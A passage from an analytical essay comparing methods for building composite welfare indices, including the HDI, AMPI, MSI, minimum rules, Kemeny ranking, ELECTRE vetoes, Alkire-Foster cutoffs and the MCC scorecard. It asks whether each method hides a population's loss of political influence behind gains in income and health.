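Fleurbaey replies that Anand confuses how much a change benefits a country with how much priority the world should give it. An extra year of life may add less to South Sudan's score because people would spend it in harder conditions. It can still deserve priority over an extra year in a rich country, because the South Sudanese are so much worse off. Anand's worry would be justified only if governments tried to maximise the sum of all countries' scores, which Fleurbaey considers a very unappealing goal. He concedes that UNDP invites the confusion by publishing national scores without assessing the world as a whole.

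Fleurbaey's distinction is convincing for life expectancy but hard to extend to influence. In a geometric index of income, health and influence, a fall in influence from 0.60 to 0.30 lowers a country's score by 0.16 if income and health are both 0.90, but by only 0.08 if both are 0.30. A longer life may well be better when one can spend it in comfort, but there is no similar reason to think that a say in government matters less to the poor, who have fewer other ways to protect themselves. Anand's objection is therefore stronger against an index that includes influence than against the HDI.

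On zeros, Fleurbaey thinks the danger is smaller than Anand suggests. Under a geometric mean, the effect of a small change in health on the index is

∂HDI / ∂Health = (1/3) × (HDI / Health)

With education and income at 0.5, the rate at which the geometric mean changes with health stays below 3 until health drops under about 0.02. Under an arithmetic mean, the rate is always 1/3. He accepts that index builders need either a very strong argument for where they place zero or a test showing that their conclusions hold under other choices. For the HDI, he would place zero at a level so catastrophic that nothing else matters. He suggests a negative number of school years as the zero for education, because people without any schooling still learn from their families.

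Anand's last point is that changes in a geometric mean are harder to explain. With an arithmetic mean, an analyst can split a change in the index into contributions that add up, such as the +0.10, +0.10 and −0.10 of the worked example. The contributions to a geometric mean do not add up, and Anand rejects the usual workaround of splitting its logarithm because that explains the logarithm rather than the index. His objection is correct, but builders can simply publish contributions that multiply. Income and health each raise the geometric score by 14% and influence lowers it by 21%, which together produce the overall rise of 4%. Like the additive contributions, these figures let readers see the damage from lost influence.

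### Why the rankings barely changed

The additive and multiplicative versions of the HDI rank countries almost identically. Their Spearman rank correlation is 0.9991, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Kendall's coefficient, which compares the order of each pair of countries, is 0.9784, so the two formulas order only about one pair in a hundred differently. For example, an arithmetic mean of the 2010 scores puts Zimbabwe ahead of the Democratic Republic of Congo, by 0.32 to 0.29, while the multiplicative version puts Congo ahead.

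The formulas agree because the components rise together across countries, as they do in V-Dem's democracy index. Adding a dimension that does not follow the others would make the formulas agree less, so the choice of mean still matters for other indices. The agreement also doesn't refute Ravallion's criticism, which concerns how one country's score changes when its health and income move in opposite directions.

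### UNDP's brief attempt to measure freedom

UNDP's first *Human Development Report*, in 1990, called freedom essential to human development but left it out of the HDI. The 1991 report introduced a separate Human Freedom Index covering 88 countries. It used 40 criteria from a guide by the human rights researcher Charles Humana and gave a country one point for each freedom it respected. Sweden and Denmark came top with 38 points, and Iraq came last with none.

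Many developing countries protested at the United Nations. They disliked being ranked by a UN agency on the judgement of one outside author, and some of his criteria reflected values they did not share. The data were also out of date, because they described 1985, before communist rule collapsed in eastern Europe.

In 1992 UNDP tried again with a Political Freedom Index, which covered political participation, the rule of law, freedom of expression, non-discrimination and personal security. UNDP published results only for groups of countries, then dropped the project. In its 2000 report, it explained that both indices had relied on judgements rather than verifiable data, and that readers could not see the basis for a score. When UNDP revised the HDI in 2010, it commissioned a background paper by the political scientist José Antonio Cheibub on how to include political capabilities, but kept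 the three existing dimensions.

The political objections explain much of this history, but the technical ones were also serious. A yes-or-no criterion cannot show a gradual decline, and a government given a low score without the supporting evidence can dismiss it as opinion. Index builders who want to measure influence today can at least publish the evidence and margin of error for each rating.

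The HDI cannot stand in for a measure of political freedom, because the two are only loosely related. The United Arab Emirates had an HDI of 0.940 in 2023 but scored 18 out of 100 in Freedom House's 2025 ratings, while Cabo Verde had an HDI of about 0.67 and scored 92. The overall correlation is positive because rich democracies rank high on both measures and poor dictatorships rank low, but judging a country's freedom from its HDI alone can be badly wrong.

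The same two countries show how much the choice of mean would matter if UNDP added freedom as a fourth, equally weighted dimension. For simplicity, each country's HDI stands for its score on the three existing dimensions.

| | HDI | Freedom | Arithmetic mean of four | Geometric mean of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Cabo Verde | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

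The Emirates stay narrowly ahead with an arithmetic mean but fall well behind with a geometric one. Political freedom is only part of human influence, but the choice of mean would matter just as much for a broader measure that diverged from welfare in the same way.

### Adjusting the index for inequality and planetary pressure

Since the 1990s UNDP has responded to most criticisms of what the HDI omits by publishing another index beside it. UNDP's *Documentation and downloads* lists versions of the HDI adjusted for inequality and for pressure on the planet. Both lower the ordinary HDI to account for these problems, and an index adjusted for lost human influence could do the same.

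The Inequality-adjusted HDI, introduced in 2010, lowers each dimension according to how unevenly people share it. The adjustment uses a measure developed by the economist Anthony Atkinson:

A = 1 − (geometric mean across people / arithmetic mean across people)

If half the population has 4 years of schooling and the other half has 16, the arithmetic mean is 10 and the geometric mean is 8, so A is 0.20 and the education score falls by a fifth. UNDP makes this adjustment for all three dimensions and then takes the geometric mean of the results. According to Open Magazine, inequality reduces India's HDI by 30%, which would bring it from 0.700 to about 0.49.

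This method treats each dimension separately, so, as Fleurbaey points out, it cannot show whether the people with the lowest incomes also have the shortest lives and the least schooling. An adjustment for influence that used separate national averages for the economy, culture and the state could likewise fail to show that the same group had lost its say in all three.

The Planetary pressures-adjusted HDI, introduced in 2020, multiplies the whole index by a single factor:

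Adjusted HDI = HDI × (1 − average pressure score)

The pressure score averages carbon dioxide emissions and raw material use, both measured per person and scaled from 0 to 1. In the 2020 report, multiplying Norway's HDI of 0.957 by its adjustment factor of 0.816 gave an adjusted score of 0.781, and the country dropped from first place to sixteenth. Because the pressure score is an average, low emissions can offset heavy material use, so even an adjustment can contain some of the compensation it is supposed to limit.

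An index could adjust for influence in the same way, by multiplying a welfare score for income and health by an influence score. The table applies this method to the worked example.

| | Start | Ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare score | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Reduction for limited influence | 40% | 70% |
| Adjusted score | 0.36 | 0.27 |

The adjusted score falls by a quarter while welfare rises by half. Because the score is the square of the geometric mean of two equal blocks, it ranks countries in the same order as that mean and can hide a loss in the same circumstances. If welfare doubled from 0.45 to 0.90 while influence halved, the adjusted score would stay at 0.27. The adjustment also shows the size of the reduction (the middle row), which would still rise from 40% to 70%. Index builders who follow this model should therefore show the reduction as prominently as the adjusted score.

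Getting an adjusted score noticed is harder than publishing one. If an index has both an unadjusted headline score and an adjusted one, journalists will probably quote the headline score. Open Magazine's article on India's results leads with the score of 0.700, which put the country in UNDP's "high human development" category for the first time, and mentions the 30% reduction in the sixth of seven points. UNDP's press release for the 2026 report, *Global Human Development Progress Derailed, UN Development Programme warns*, gives figures for the ordinary HDI but for neither adjusted version.

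### What the 2026 report added

UNDP's report, published on 1 December 2026, keeps the HDI's three dimensions and may contain a current example of offsetting. Pandey (2026) writes in *Global human development progress hits 35-year low* that expected years of schooling have declined, but the global HDI still rose slightly in 2025. If that decline also occurred in 2025, gains in the other components more than offset it, even with the geometric mean.

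The report also introduces two new measures. A pilot Planetary Hazards Index combines exposure to six dangers, including extreme heat and flooding. The Nature Relationship Index scores 152 countries and territories on whether people have access to nature, respect it and safeguard it. UNDP's *The Nature Relationship Index* (2026) presents it as a complement to the HDI and keeps the two separate because they show little association across countries, so neither can be inferred from the other. The average Nature Relationship Index score is 0.62 for countries with low human development and 0.61 for those with very high human development.

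That reasoning also applies to influence, if influence moves independently of welfare. UNDP has no separate index of influence. Its closest measure is the Gender Inequality Index, which includes women's share of seats in parliament, but that share would stay the same if parliament lost all its power.

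## Penalties for imbalance and scores set by the weakest dimension

When people grow richer and healthier but lose influence, their country's scores become uneven. Some composite indices subtract a penalty for unevenness, and others base all or part of the headline score on the weakest dimension. Although these rules are often called "non-compensatory", several still hide the loss in the worked example, where income and health rise from 0.60 to 0.90 and influence falls from 0.60 to 0.30.

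### Subtracting a penalty for spread

Matteo Mazziotta and Adriano Pareto of Istat, Italy's statistical institute, developed the best-known penalty of this kind. Their 2017 paper, *Measuring Well-Being Over Time*, describes its current form, the Adjusted Mazziotta-Pareto Index (AMPI). Istat uses it to measure well-being in the Italian regions, and Mexico's statistical institute uses it for the Mexican states.

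The calculation has three steps:

1. Convert each indicator to a scale that runs from 70 to 130 between fixed goalposts. A score of x on a scale from 0 to 1 becomes 70 + 60x.
2. Calculate the mean M and the standard deviation S of the country's scores.
3. Subtract the standard deviation multiplied by the coefficient of variation, S/M:

AMPI = M − S²/M

In the worked example, the three scores of 0.60 become 106, so the index starts at 106 with no penalty. Ten years later the scores are 124, 124 and 88. Their mean is 112 and their variance is (12² + 12² + 24²)/3 = 288, so the penalty is 288/112, or about 2.6. The index rises to 109.4 because the mean has gained 6 points and the penalty subtracts only 2.6.

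The penalty is small because the scale starts at 70. Adding 70 to every score raises the mean, which is the penalty's denominator, but leaves the spread unchanged. Mariani and colleagues write the same formula for scores between 0 and 1. On that scale the result is 0.70 − 0.08/0.70 = 0.586, so the index falls. Whether the index shows the loss therefore depends on the choice of scale. In this example it does so only if the scale's lowest value is less than a tenth of its width.

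Starting the scale at zero also allows an improvement to lower the index. If health and influence are both at 0.10 and income rises from 0.80 to 0.90, the index drops from 0.007 to −0.021. This can't happen with three dimensions on the scale from 70 to 130.

Mazziotta and Pareto call their index non-compensatory, but explain in a footnote that they mean "not fully compensatory". A real case of the difference appears in an earlier paper of theirs, *Comparing Two Non-Compensatory Composite Indices to Measure Changes over Time* (2015), which scored 21 Italian regions and provinces on life expectancy, income inequality, employment, education and greenhouse gas emissions in 2004 and 2011. The AMPI rose in all 21, even though the lowest of the five scores fell in five of them, all in the south.

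Campania had the largest such fall. Its employment rate dropped from 49.2% to 43.1%, while life expectancy rose by a year and fewer adults had a low level of education. The region's lowest score fell from 76.9 to 66.7, but its AMPI rose from 87.8 to 89.6.

### A penalty that weakens as welfare rises

The Multidimensional Synthesis of Indicators (MSI) works with shortfalls, meaning the distance between each score and 1. Biggeri, Bortolotti and Mauro (2021), in *The Analysis of Well-Being Using the Income-Adjusted Multidimensional Synthesis of Indicators*, give the formula for k dimensions:

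MSI = 1 − [((1 − x₁)^g + … + (1 − x_k)^g) / k]^(1/g)

At g = 1 this is the arithmetic mean. As g rises, the largest shortfall counts for more, and the index approaches the minimum. A single zero would make a geometric mean zero, but it does not make this index zero.

When g is 2, the average of the squared shortfalls (0.10, 0.10 and 0.70) is 0.17. Its square root is 0.412, so the index is 0.588, slightly below its starting value. In this example, the index falls if g is above about 1.87.

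The simplest version of the index, however, sets g to 1 divided by the country's average score, so countries with higher averages may substitute more freely between dimensions. In the worked example, g drops from 1.67 to 1.43 over the decade and the index rises to 0.648. The gains in income and health both offset the loss of influence and weaken the penalty for it.

Biggeri and colleagues argue that an index should let strengths offset weaknesses more fully for people who are better off. They give the example of two people whose cars break down, where the richer one has more ways to cope and to keep up the other parts of life. This is reasonable for a car, but a population that has lost its say in government may not be able to use its wealth to regain it.

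An index builder can adapt the formula to this concern, because g may be any function that is at least 1. Biggeri and colleagues propose an income-adjusted version in which income sets the exponent but is not one of the dimensions. A builder could use influence to set the exponent instead, making g equal to 1 divided by the influence score. The exponent would then rise from 1.67 to 3.33, and the index would fall from 0.60 to 0.50. Influence would also have to remain a dimension, because if it only set the exponent, the two remaining scores would both be 0.90 and the index would be 0.90 however little influence people had.

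*Eat AND Study but Wii OR Ski!* (Krishnakumar and Biggeri, 2022) later extends this approach by sorting dimensions into groups, such as basic and non-basic, and allowing different rates of substitution within and between them. Someone building an index could class human influence as basic and limit how much any other dimension can compensate for its loss.

There is little evidence that such indices fit people's experience better. In survey data on about 13,800 people in China, Biggeri and colleagues found that the income-adjusted version had a correlation of 0.25 with how people rated their own quality of life, compared with 0.24 for a simple average and 0.18 for a geometric mean. Satisfaction would in any case be a poor test of an index that includes influence.

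### Letting the weakest dimension decide

The strictest rule uses the lowest dimension score as the headline score, which reduces the headline score from 0.60 to 0.30 in the worked example. *A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index* traces the idea to Liebig's law of the minimum in agronomy, which holds that the nutrient in shortest supply limits a crop's growth. The analogy fits influence only in part, because people with little influence still benefit from a longer life, whereas a crop that lacks nitrogen gains little from more phosphorus.

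A milder rule, which the review calls a co-limitation proxy, averages the minimum and the arithmetic mean. In the review's example, a minimum of 0.30 and a mean of 0.70 give a score of 0.50. While influence is the lowest of three dimensions, it effectively has two thirds of the weight and the other two have one sixth each, so offsetting one unit of lost influence takes four units of health. This ratio applies as soon as influence drops below the other scores, whereas under a power mean it rises gradually as influence falls.

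In Campania, the average of the two figures would have fallen from about 84.4 to 80.3. Mazziotta and Pareto print 89.8 and 91.7 for this rule, but those values are the averages of the mean and the AMPI and do not follow from their formula.

Another option in the review converts each dimension's score x to x/(k + x), which levels off as x rises, and multiplies the results. Here k is the score at which the term reaches half its maximum. If k is 0.30 for every dimension, the product falls from 0.296 to 0.281, because gains in income and health count for less when income and health are already high. In this example, the product falls for any k below about 1.4.

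The next table compares these rules further. The third column assumes that income and health rise by 0.03 a year while influence falls by 0.03 a year. The last column shows how far influence could fall, with income and health at 1, before the headline score went below 0.60.

| Rule | Score after ten years | First year below 0.60 | Lowest hidden level of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMPI, scale of 70 to 130 | 0.657 (109.4) | None | 0.09 |
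| AMPI formula, scale of 0 to 1 | 0.586 | Ninth | 0.27 |
| MSI, g = 1/average | 0.648 | None | 0.13 |
| MSI, g = 2 | 0.588 | Ninth | 0.31 |
| Average of minimum and mean | 0.50 | First | 0.40 |
| Minimum | 0.30 | First | 0.60 |
| Median | 0.90 | None | 0 |

The timing matters if people need influence to defend it. The two versions that end just below 0.60 give no warning for eight years, by which time influence has dropped to 0.36. A harmonic mean would fall below 0.60 in the seventh year.

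### Publishing the mean and the minimum as a range

An index builder who can't choose between the mean and the minimum can publish both. Mazziotta and Pareto (2020), in *Composite Indices Construction*, call the range between them a performance interval. It reflects disagreement about how much offsetting to allow, not sampling error, so it isn't a confidence interval. The width of the interval measures the imbalance. In the worked example, the interval starts as a single point at 0.60 and ends as a range from 0.30 to 0.70, a width of 0.40.

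A country whose minimum is higher than another's mean does better however much offsetting a reader accepts. In the paper's data on Italian well-being in 2017, Calabria's range of 81.7 to 86.2 lies just above Sicily's range of 75.8 to 81.6. The worked example has no such clear answer, since the later range contains the starting value. This ambiguity is appropriate because welfare rose and influence fell over the decade.

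How well a range warns readers about imbalance depends largely on which end the publisher puts in the headline. *Monitoring Multidimensional Phenomena with a Multicriteria Composite Performance Interval Approach* (Garcia-Bernabeu and Hilario-Caballero, 2021) applies a similar range to the circular economy in 28 European countries, and suggests ranking countries by the upper end and adding one to three stars for balance. In the worked example, the upper end rises to 0.70. The stars might not warn readers either, because they depend on the width of a country's range as a share of the maximum width. If the maximum comes from the same year's sample and imbalance doubles everywhere, every country keeps the same number of stars.

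### Thirteen methods and ten invented countries

The broadest recent comparison of these rules is *A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index*, which Ricardo da Silva Vieira of Técnico Lisboa and 20 co-authors released in July 2026. It asks how to build an index of "sustainable and inclusive wellbeing" and sets nine conditions:

- The indicators make up wellbeing, and are not symptoms of a single underlying cause, so they need not be correlated.
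- Inequality within a country lowers its score.
- A country gets no credit for wellbeing that it achieves by harming others.
- No dimension can fully make up for another.
- Uneven performance lowers the score.
- Present wellbeing does not undermine future wellbeing.
- The index reflects diminishing returns and thresholds.
- Environmental ceilings act as firm limits.
- So do minimum levels for human needs.

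The review finds no method that meets all nine conditions. The limit on substitution and the minimum levels matter most for detecting a hidden loss of influence. The condition on uneven performance is less useful, because a country that scores 0.30 on every dimension has no unevenness to penalize.

The review compares thirteen methods by using each to rank ten invented countries. Each country has scores for carbon emissions, material use, life expectancy, education and income, where a higher score is always better. Country C is the hard case because it scores 0.93 for income, 0.74 for life expectancy and 0.70 for education, but zero on both environmental dimensions.

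| Method | Rank of country C out of ten |
|---|---|
| First principal component | 1 |
| Median of percentile ranks | 6 |
| Index based on neuroscience and machine learning | 7 |
| Arithmetic mean | 8 |
| Geometric mean, minimum, or average of minimum and mean | 9 |
| Weighted sum or "benefit of the doubt", with at least half the weight on the environment | 10 |
| Multi-criteria mapping with an environmental veto | Excluded |

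C ranks first under principal components because the environmental scores receive negative weights. The veto disqualifies any country that scores below 0.2 on either environmental dimension, including C. If the environmental dimensions measured human influence instead, C would resemble a rich, healthy country whose people have almost no say, and it would rank first or be disqualified depending on the method.

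The review also reports rank correlations of up to 0.98 among the averaging methods. The outranking methods, which compare countries in pairs, correlate at 0.94 to 0.96 with one another but at only 0.54 to 0.60 with the arithmetic mean. The review concludes that switching methods changes the policy message.

These correlations are unreliable because many of them do not match the review's own table of ranks. The review reports a correlation of −0.14 between the arithmetic mean and principal components, but the ranks give about 0.55. It reports 0.86 between the arithmetic mean and a "saturation" rule, which averages the square roots of the scores, but the recalculated value is 0.99. The saturation rule ranks countries in the same order as a power mean with an exponent of one half, which allows more offsetting than a geometric mean does, although the review groups the rule with the minimum as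 a limiting-factor method.

The review also acknowledges that its data are fictitious, cover a single year and deliberately include strong trade-offs, and that different weights or veto levels could change the rankings. It adds that none of the methods deals with the balance between present and future wellbeing. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the rules can give different results for an extreme country, but it doesn't show how often they would do so for real ones.

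The review recommends the AMPI and the MSI, whose developers Mazziotta and Mario Biggeri are among its authors, but does not apply either index to the ten countries. With the AMPI on its usual scale and the MSI's g set to 1 divided by the average, both indices rank C ninth on the same scores, one place lower than the arithmetic mean ranks it.

### The median leaves the loss out

The European Commission's Resilience Dashboard converts each indicator to a percentile rank among all countries and years and takes the median. The review calls this method highly non-compensatory and recommends it for spotting critical shortfalls. In the worked example, the median of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.30 is 0.90, the same score the index would give if it left out influence.

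The description is partly correct, because an extremely high score in one dimension can't raise the median without limit, as it can an arithmetic mean. But an extremely low score has limited effect too. With three dimensions, any one can drop to zero without lowering the median below the lower of the other two. With five, any two can drop to zero without lowering the median below the lowest of the other three.

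Country C has two zeros out of five, and the median ranks it two places higher than the arithmetic mean does. Recalculating the correlation between the two methods from the ranks gives about 0.95, not the 0.44 printed in the review, so the median is less of an alternative to averaging than the printed figure suggests.

The median can still be useful within the influence dimension. If a builder has five indicators of citizens' control over the state and suspects that one is faulty in some countries, the median keeps the bad reading from distorting the dimension's score. Taking the median across dimensions, however, can hide the low score that the index is meant to show.

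### Objections to the minimum

The minimum never lets gains in welfare offset lost influence once influence is the lowest score, but it has serious drawbacks. It passes on the whole measurement error of the weakest dimension, whereas an average of three dimensions passes on only a third of that error. Influence is harder to measure than income or life expectancy, so the headline score may rest entirely on the least reliable data. Mazziotta and Pareto also warn that the lowest value is often an outlier.

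Random error also biases the minimum downward. Suppose the true scores are all 0.60 and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The lowest of three readings will average about 0.56, and the lowest of ten about 0.52. Countries would appear to do worse because the index had more dimensions. Such errors could explain a fall from 0.60 to 0.55, but not the fall from 0.60 to 0.30.

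The minimum can also give no credit for partial progress. If health is at 0.90 and income and influence are both at 0.30, raising influence to 0.50 leaves the headline score at 0.30 until income rises too. A government that wants a better score would have no reason to start with influence alone. The average of the minimum and the mean would give a modest reward for the same change, rising from 0.40 to 0.43.

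Finally, the minimum does not respond to changes in any other dimension. At the end of the worked example, health could fall from 0.90 to 0.31 and the score would stay at 0.30. Mazziotta and Pareto found a similar effect in data on life expectancy, education, employment and income in 30 OECD countries. Greece, Mexico and Portugal all scored zero because each had the lowest value on at least one indicator, although people in Greece lived six years longer than people in Mexico and had about 50% more income. Removing life expectancy from the index changed the rank of only three countries, whereas removing any one indicator from the AMPI moved countries by between 1.5 and 2.1 places on average.

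This last objection applies to influence as well, because the minimum depends only on whichever dimension is lowest. If Cabo Verde's freedom score fell from 0.92 to 0.75 while its HDI rose from about 0.67 to 0.75, the index would rise by about 0.08 despite the large loss of freedom. To make such a loss count from the start, a builder has to set a condition on influence itself that applies whatever the other scores are.

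## Majority comparisons, vetoes and minimum thresholds

The OECD handbook describes a method for index builders who don't want gains in welfare to offset a loss of influence. The method compares countries two at a time and counts the indicators that favour each one, ignoring the size of the differences. The handbook classes it as non-compensatory, but it doesn't protect influence, and it can hide a loss that a simple average would show. Vetoes and minimum thresholds do protect a chosen dimension, but someone has to set the limit and justify it.

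### Ranking by majority

For each pair of countries j and k, the builder adds up the weights of the indicators on which j does better, plus half the weights of those on which the two are level:

e(j, k) = weights where j is ahead + ½ × weights where j and k tie

The weights sum to 1, so e(j, k) + e(k, j) = 1. The builder then scores every possible ranking by adding up e(j, k) for all the pairs in which that ranking places j above k, and chooses the ranking with the highest total.

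Only the order of the countries on each indicator matters, so the builder doesn't need to choose minimum and maximum values for rescaling and can mix measured quantities with grades such as "good" and "poor". An indicator with twice the weight counts twice as much in every comparison, as most readers assume. The weights don't determine how large a gain on one indicator makes up for a loss on another.

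The idea comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who wrote about elections in 1785. One of his examples, with indicators in place of voters, has 60 indicators and three countries:

| Number of indicators | Order of the countries, best first |
|---|---|
| 23 | a, b, c |
| 17 | b, c, a |
| 2 | b, a, c |
| 10 | c, a, b |
| 8 | c, b, a |

Country a beats b by 33 indicators to 27, b beats c by 42 to 18, and c beats a by 35 to 25. These majorities form a cycle, so no country beats both of the others. John Kemeny's method, proposed in 1959, resolves the cycle by choosing the ranking with the most total support across the pairwise comparisons. That ranking is b, c, a, with 42 + 35 + 27 = 104, ahead of a, b, c with 100 and the other four with between 76 and 94. It overrides only the narrowest majority, a's over b.

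Jean-Charles de Borda, a contemporary of Condorcet, gave points for each place instead. With two points for first place and one for second, b gets 69, a gets 58 and c gets 53. Kemeny's rule also puts b first but ranks c above a. The OECD handbook objects that Borda's rule places b above a although 33 indicators rank a above b. Kemeny's rule does the same, so in this example the objection applies to both.

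A better argument against Borda's rule is that the result can depend on countries that have no chance of winning. In an example with seven indicators, country a gets 13 points under Borda's rule, b gets 12, c 11 and d 6. If the builder drops last-placed d, the order of the other three reverses, with 8 points for c, 7 for b and 6 for a. Kemeny's rule puts c first on these data with or without d. Such reversals can also happen under Kemeny's rule, but according to the handbook they are less likely than under Borda's.

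Kemeny's rule also has practical drawbacks. Ten countries can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways and twenty in about 2.4 billion billion, so larger indices need algorithms that search without checking every ranking. Ties are also common when there are few indicators. In the handbook's test on five countries and eight technology indicators, three rankings share the top score. The United States is first in one, second in another and third in the remaining one, because it splits the indicators four to four with both Finland and Sweden.

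### Two small gains outvote any loss

In the worked example, the later year scores higher than the starting year on income and health but lower on influence. With equal weights, the later year leads on two thirds of the total weight, so the majority method ranks it above the starting year. The margin would be the same if influence had fallen to zero.

The majority method would give the same result if income and health had barely improved. Suppose they rise from 0.60 to 0.61 while influence halves to 0.30. The simple average drops to 0.51, but the majority method still ranks the later year first. In this case the majority method, which many people call non-compensatory, hides a loss that the simple average would show, even though the simple average is the most compensatory of the usual formulas.

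South Korea's position in the handbook's technology index, which covers 23 countries in full, shows a similar effect in real data. Korea ranks fifth with a simple average, sixteenth with a geometric mean and ninth by majority comparisons. Its figure for internet hosts was 4.8, against 200.2 for Finland. A gap that large sharply lowers Korea's geometric mean, but a majority comparison counts it as one lost indicator out of eight.

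Borda's rule restores some information about the size of differences, but erratically. If only the two years of the worked example are ranked, the later year wins by 2 points to 1. Suppose the ranking also includes two other countries, with income and health below 0.60 and influence scores of 0.40 and 0.50. The starting year then gets 2 points each for income and health and 3 for influence, a total of 7. The later year gets 3, 3 and 0, a total of 6. The starting year now ranks higher because two unrelated countries score between 0.30 and 0.60 on influence.

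Majority comparisons limit the effect of a very large gain in one dimension, since no rise in income can contribute more than income's weight. This is useful when an indicator has extreme values. But the method doesn't protect any particular dimension, because gains in enough other dimensions can always outweigh a loss in that one.

There is also little reason to trust a majority of dimensions. Condorcet assumed that voters judge independently and that each is more often right than wrong, in which case the ranking with the most support is most likely to be true. Income and influence are separate facts about a country rather than imperfect judgments of the same fact, so a country can really be ahead on one and behind on the other. Counting dimensions doesn't show which of them matters more.

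### How a veto works in ELECTRE

ELECTRE, a family of methods that Bernard Roy began in the 1960s, combines majority comparisons with a veto. An analyst who uses it tests whether option A is at least as good as option B, and two conditions must hold:

- The criteria on which A is at least as good as B carry enough weight, for example 60% of the total.
- B is not ahead of A on any criterion by more than that criterion's veto threshold.

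Suppose the veto threshold for influence is 0.20. In the worked example, two thirds of the weight favours the later year, but its influence score is 0.30 lower, so the veto prevents it from outranking the starting year. The starting year can't outrank the later year either, because only a third of the weight supports it. The two years are therefore incomparable. The veto blocks the conclusion that life improved overall without implying that it got worse, which seems right for a decade in which people became healthier and richer but lost half their influence.

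This veto applies to the gap between two options, so a slow decline can fail to trigger it. If influence falls by 0.03 a year, the gap between one year and the next never exceeds 0.20, but the gap from the starting year does after seven years. A builder who uses ELECTRE to track change should therefore compare every year with a fixed base year.

A veto can also apply to a level. *A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index* sets one at 0.2 for its two environmental dimensions. That veto would not apply to an invented country with perfect environmental scores and zeros for life expectancy, education and income. A veto protects only the dimensions that the index's builder names, so an environmental veto does not protect human influence.

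### Strict priority and its ties

Strict priority for influence, which uses income and health only to break ties, is easy to apply, whether or not it is morally justified. In the worked example, every year after the first ranks below the one before it.

Majority ranking gives influence strict priority if influence has more than half the total weight, because influence then decides every comparison between countries that differ on it. The OECD handbook treats this as a fault, likens such an indicator to a dictator, and advises that no dimension should have more than half the weight. An index builder who wants influence to come first can deliberately give it more than half.

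To stop measurement error from deciding the ranking, the builder could treat small differences as ties, but that creates a new problem. Suppose any gap of 0.05 or less in influence counts as a tie:

| Year | Influence | Income and health |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.52 | 0.80 |

B ties with A on influence and is ahead on welfare, so B ranks higher. C beats B for the same reason. But A is 0.08 ahead of C on influence, so A beats C, and the three years form a cycle. A government judged only on the change since the previous year could keep trading influence for welfare in small steps and win every comparison.

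The builder can avoid the cycle by sorting influence scores into fixed bands, such as 0.40 to 0.60 and 0.60 to 0.80, and comparing bands before anything else. The order is then always consistent, but the edge of each band is a threshold and is as difficult to set as any other.

### Alkire and Foster's two cutoffs

Sabina Alkire and James Foster developed a method for measuring poverty that applies thresholds to people instead of countries. The global Multidimensional Poverty Index uses it. Each indicator has a cutoff below which a person counts as deprived, and a further cutoff, k, sets the weighted share of deprivations at which a person counts as poor. The index multiplies two figures:

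M = H × A

H is the share of people who are poor, and A is the average weighted share of deprivations among them. A high income cannot offset a person's deprivation in health, because income above its cutoff gets no extra credit.

In the worked example, suppose that income, health and influence each have a weight of one third and a cutoff of 0.40, and that everyone has the national scores. Nobody is deprived at the start. Ten years later everyone is deprived only in influence, so each person's share of deprivations is one third. If k is one third, everyone counts as poor and M rises from 0 to 0.33. If k is one half, nobody counts as poor and M stays at 0, so setting k too high removes the protection that the cutoff for influence was supposed to give.

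The European Union's measure of people at risk of poverty or social exclusion avoids this by counting any household that falls into at least one of three categories. An index meant to detect a loss of influence needs the same rule, at least for the influence dimension.

Gains in one dimension can still offset losses in another when the builder adds up results across the population. Suppose 40% of people are deprived only in health at the start. Ten years later nobody is deprived in health, but 30% are deprived only in influence. With k at one third, M falls from 0.13 to 0.10, so poverty seems to have eased. M hides the rise in the share of people deprived in influence, from zero to 30%, so the builder has to publish that share separately.

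### Verdicts written as rules

The builder of an index can also classify cases with "if… then" rules, which need no weights. *An Explainable and Interpretable Composite Indicator Based on Decision Rules* (Corrente, Greco and colleagues, 2025) derives such rules from cases that somebody has already classified. One example is that if a country's life expectancy is at most 59 years and its mean schooling is at most 5, then it has low human development. Readers can see exactly which conditions produced a verdict, and the method also works with grades and missing values.

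Rules learned from examples can look more protective than they are. Corrente and colleagues apply their method to the Glasgow Coma Scale, which adds up scores for eye opening, speech and movement to grade a patient's consciousness after a brain injury. From 21 invented patients, they derive the rule that anyone whose movement is no better than "abnormal extension" is a severe case. The scale itself has no such veto. A patient with 2 points for abnormal extension and full marks for eyes and speech would score 11, which the scale classes as moderate. The rule holds for the 21 patients because none of them has that unlikely combination.

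Rules learned from past countries could mislead in the same way. If very low influence had always occurred alongside poor welfare, the method might produce a rule that any country with very low influence does badly. The rule would fit those data, but the scoring behind it might still let a rich, healthy country pass with no influence. It is safer to write the veto in directly, so that a country with influence below 0.40 gets a verdict no better than "at risk", whatever its other scores.

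### The Millennium Challenge scorecard

The Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC), an American aid agency founded in 2004, uses mandatory tests to decide which countries it will consider for large grants known as compacts. MCC's *Selection Criteria and Methodology Report for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) lists 22 indicators of just government, economic freedom and investment in people. To pass the scorecard, a country must meet three conditions:

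- It passes at least 11 of the 22 indicators.
- It scores above 25 out of 60 on Personal Freedom, which covers expression, association, the rule of law and personal autonomy.
- It scores above the median of its income group on Control of Corruption, or above 17 out of 40 on Government Accountability.

MCC calls the last two conditions "hard hurdles" because a country that misses either one fails, however many other indicators it passes. Rwanda failed this way in 2026. The table compares it with Benin, which is in the same income group, using scores from MCC's *2026 Country Scorebook*.

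| | Rwanda | Benin | Needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators passed | 15 | 15 | 11 |
| Average percentile in income group | 71 | 67 | No requirement |
| Personal Freedom | 22.7 | 33.7 | Above 25 |
| Control of Corruption | 1.65 | 0.93 | Above 0, or pass the next test |
| Government Accountability | 14.8 | 20.5 | Above 17, or pass the previous test |
| **Scorecard** | **Failed** | **Passed** | |

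Rwanda had the best score in its group on seven indicators, including the rule of law and government effectiveness. An average of percentile ranks would put it ahead of Benin, but the Personal Freedom test reverses that order. In November 2026, allAfrica's *Liberia Passes MCC 2026 Scorecard* (2026) described the same conditions and reported that Liberia had met them while passing only 12 indicators.

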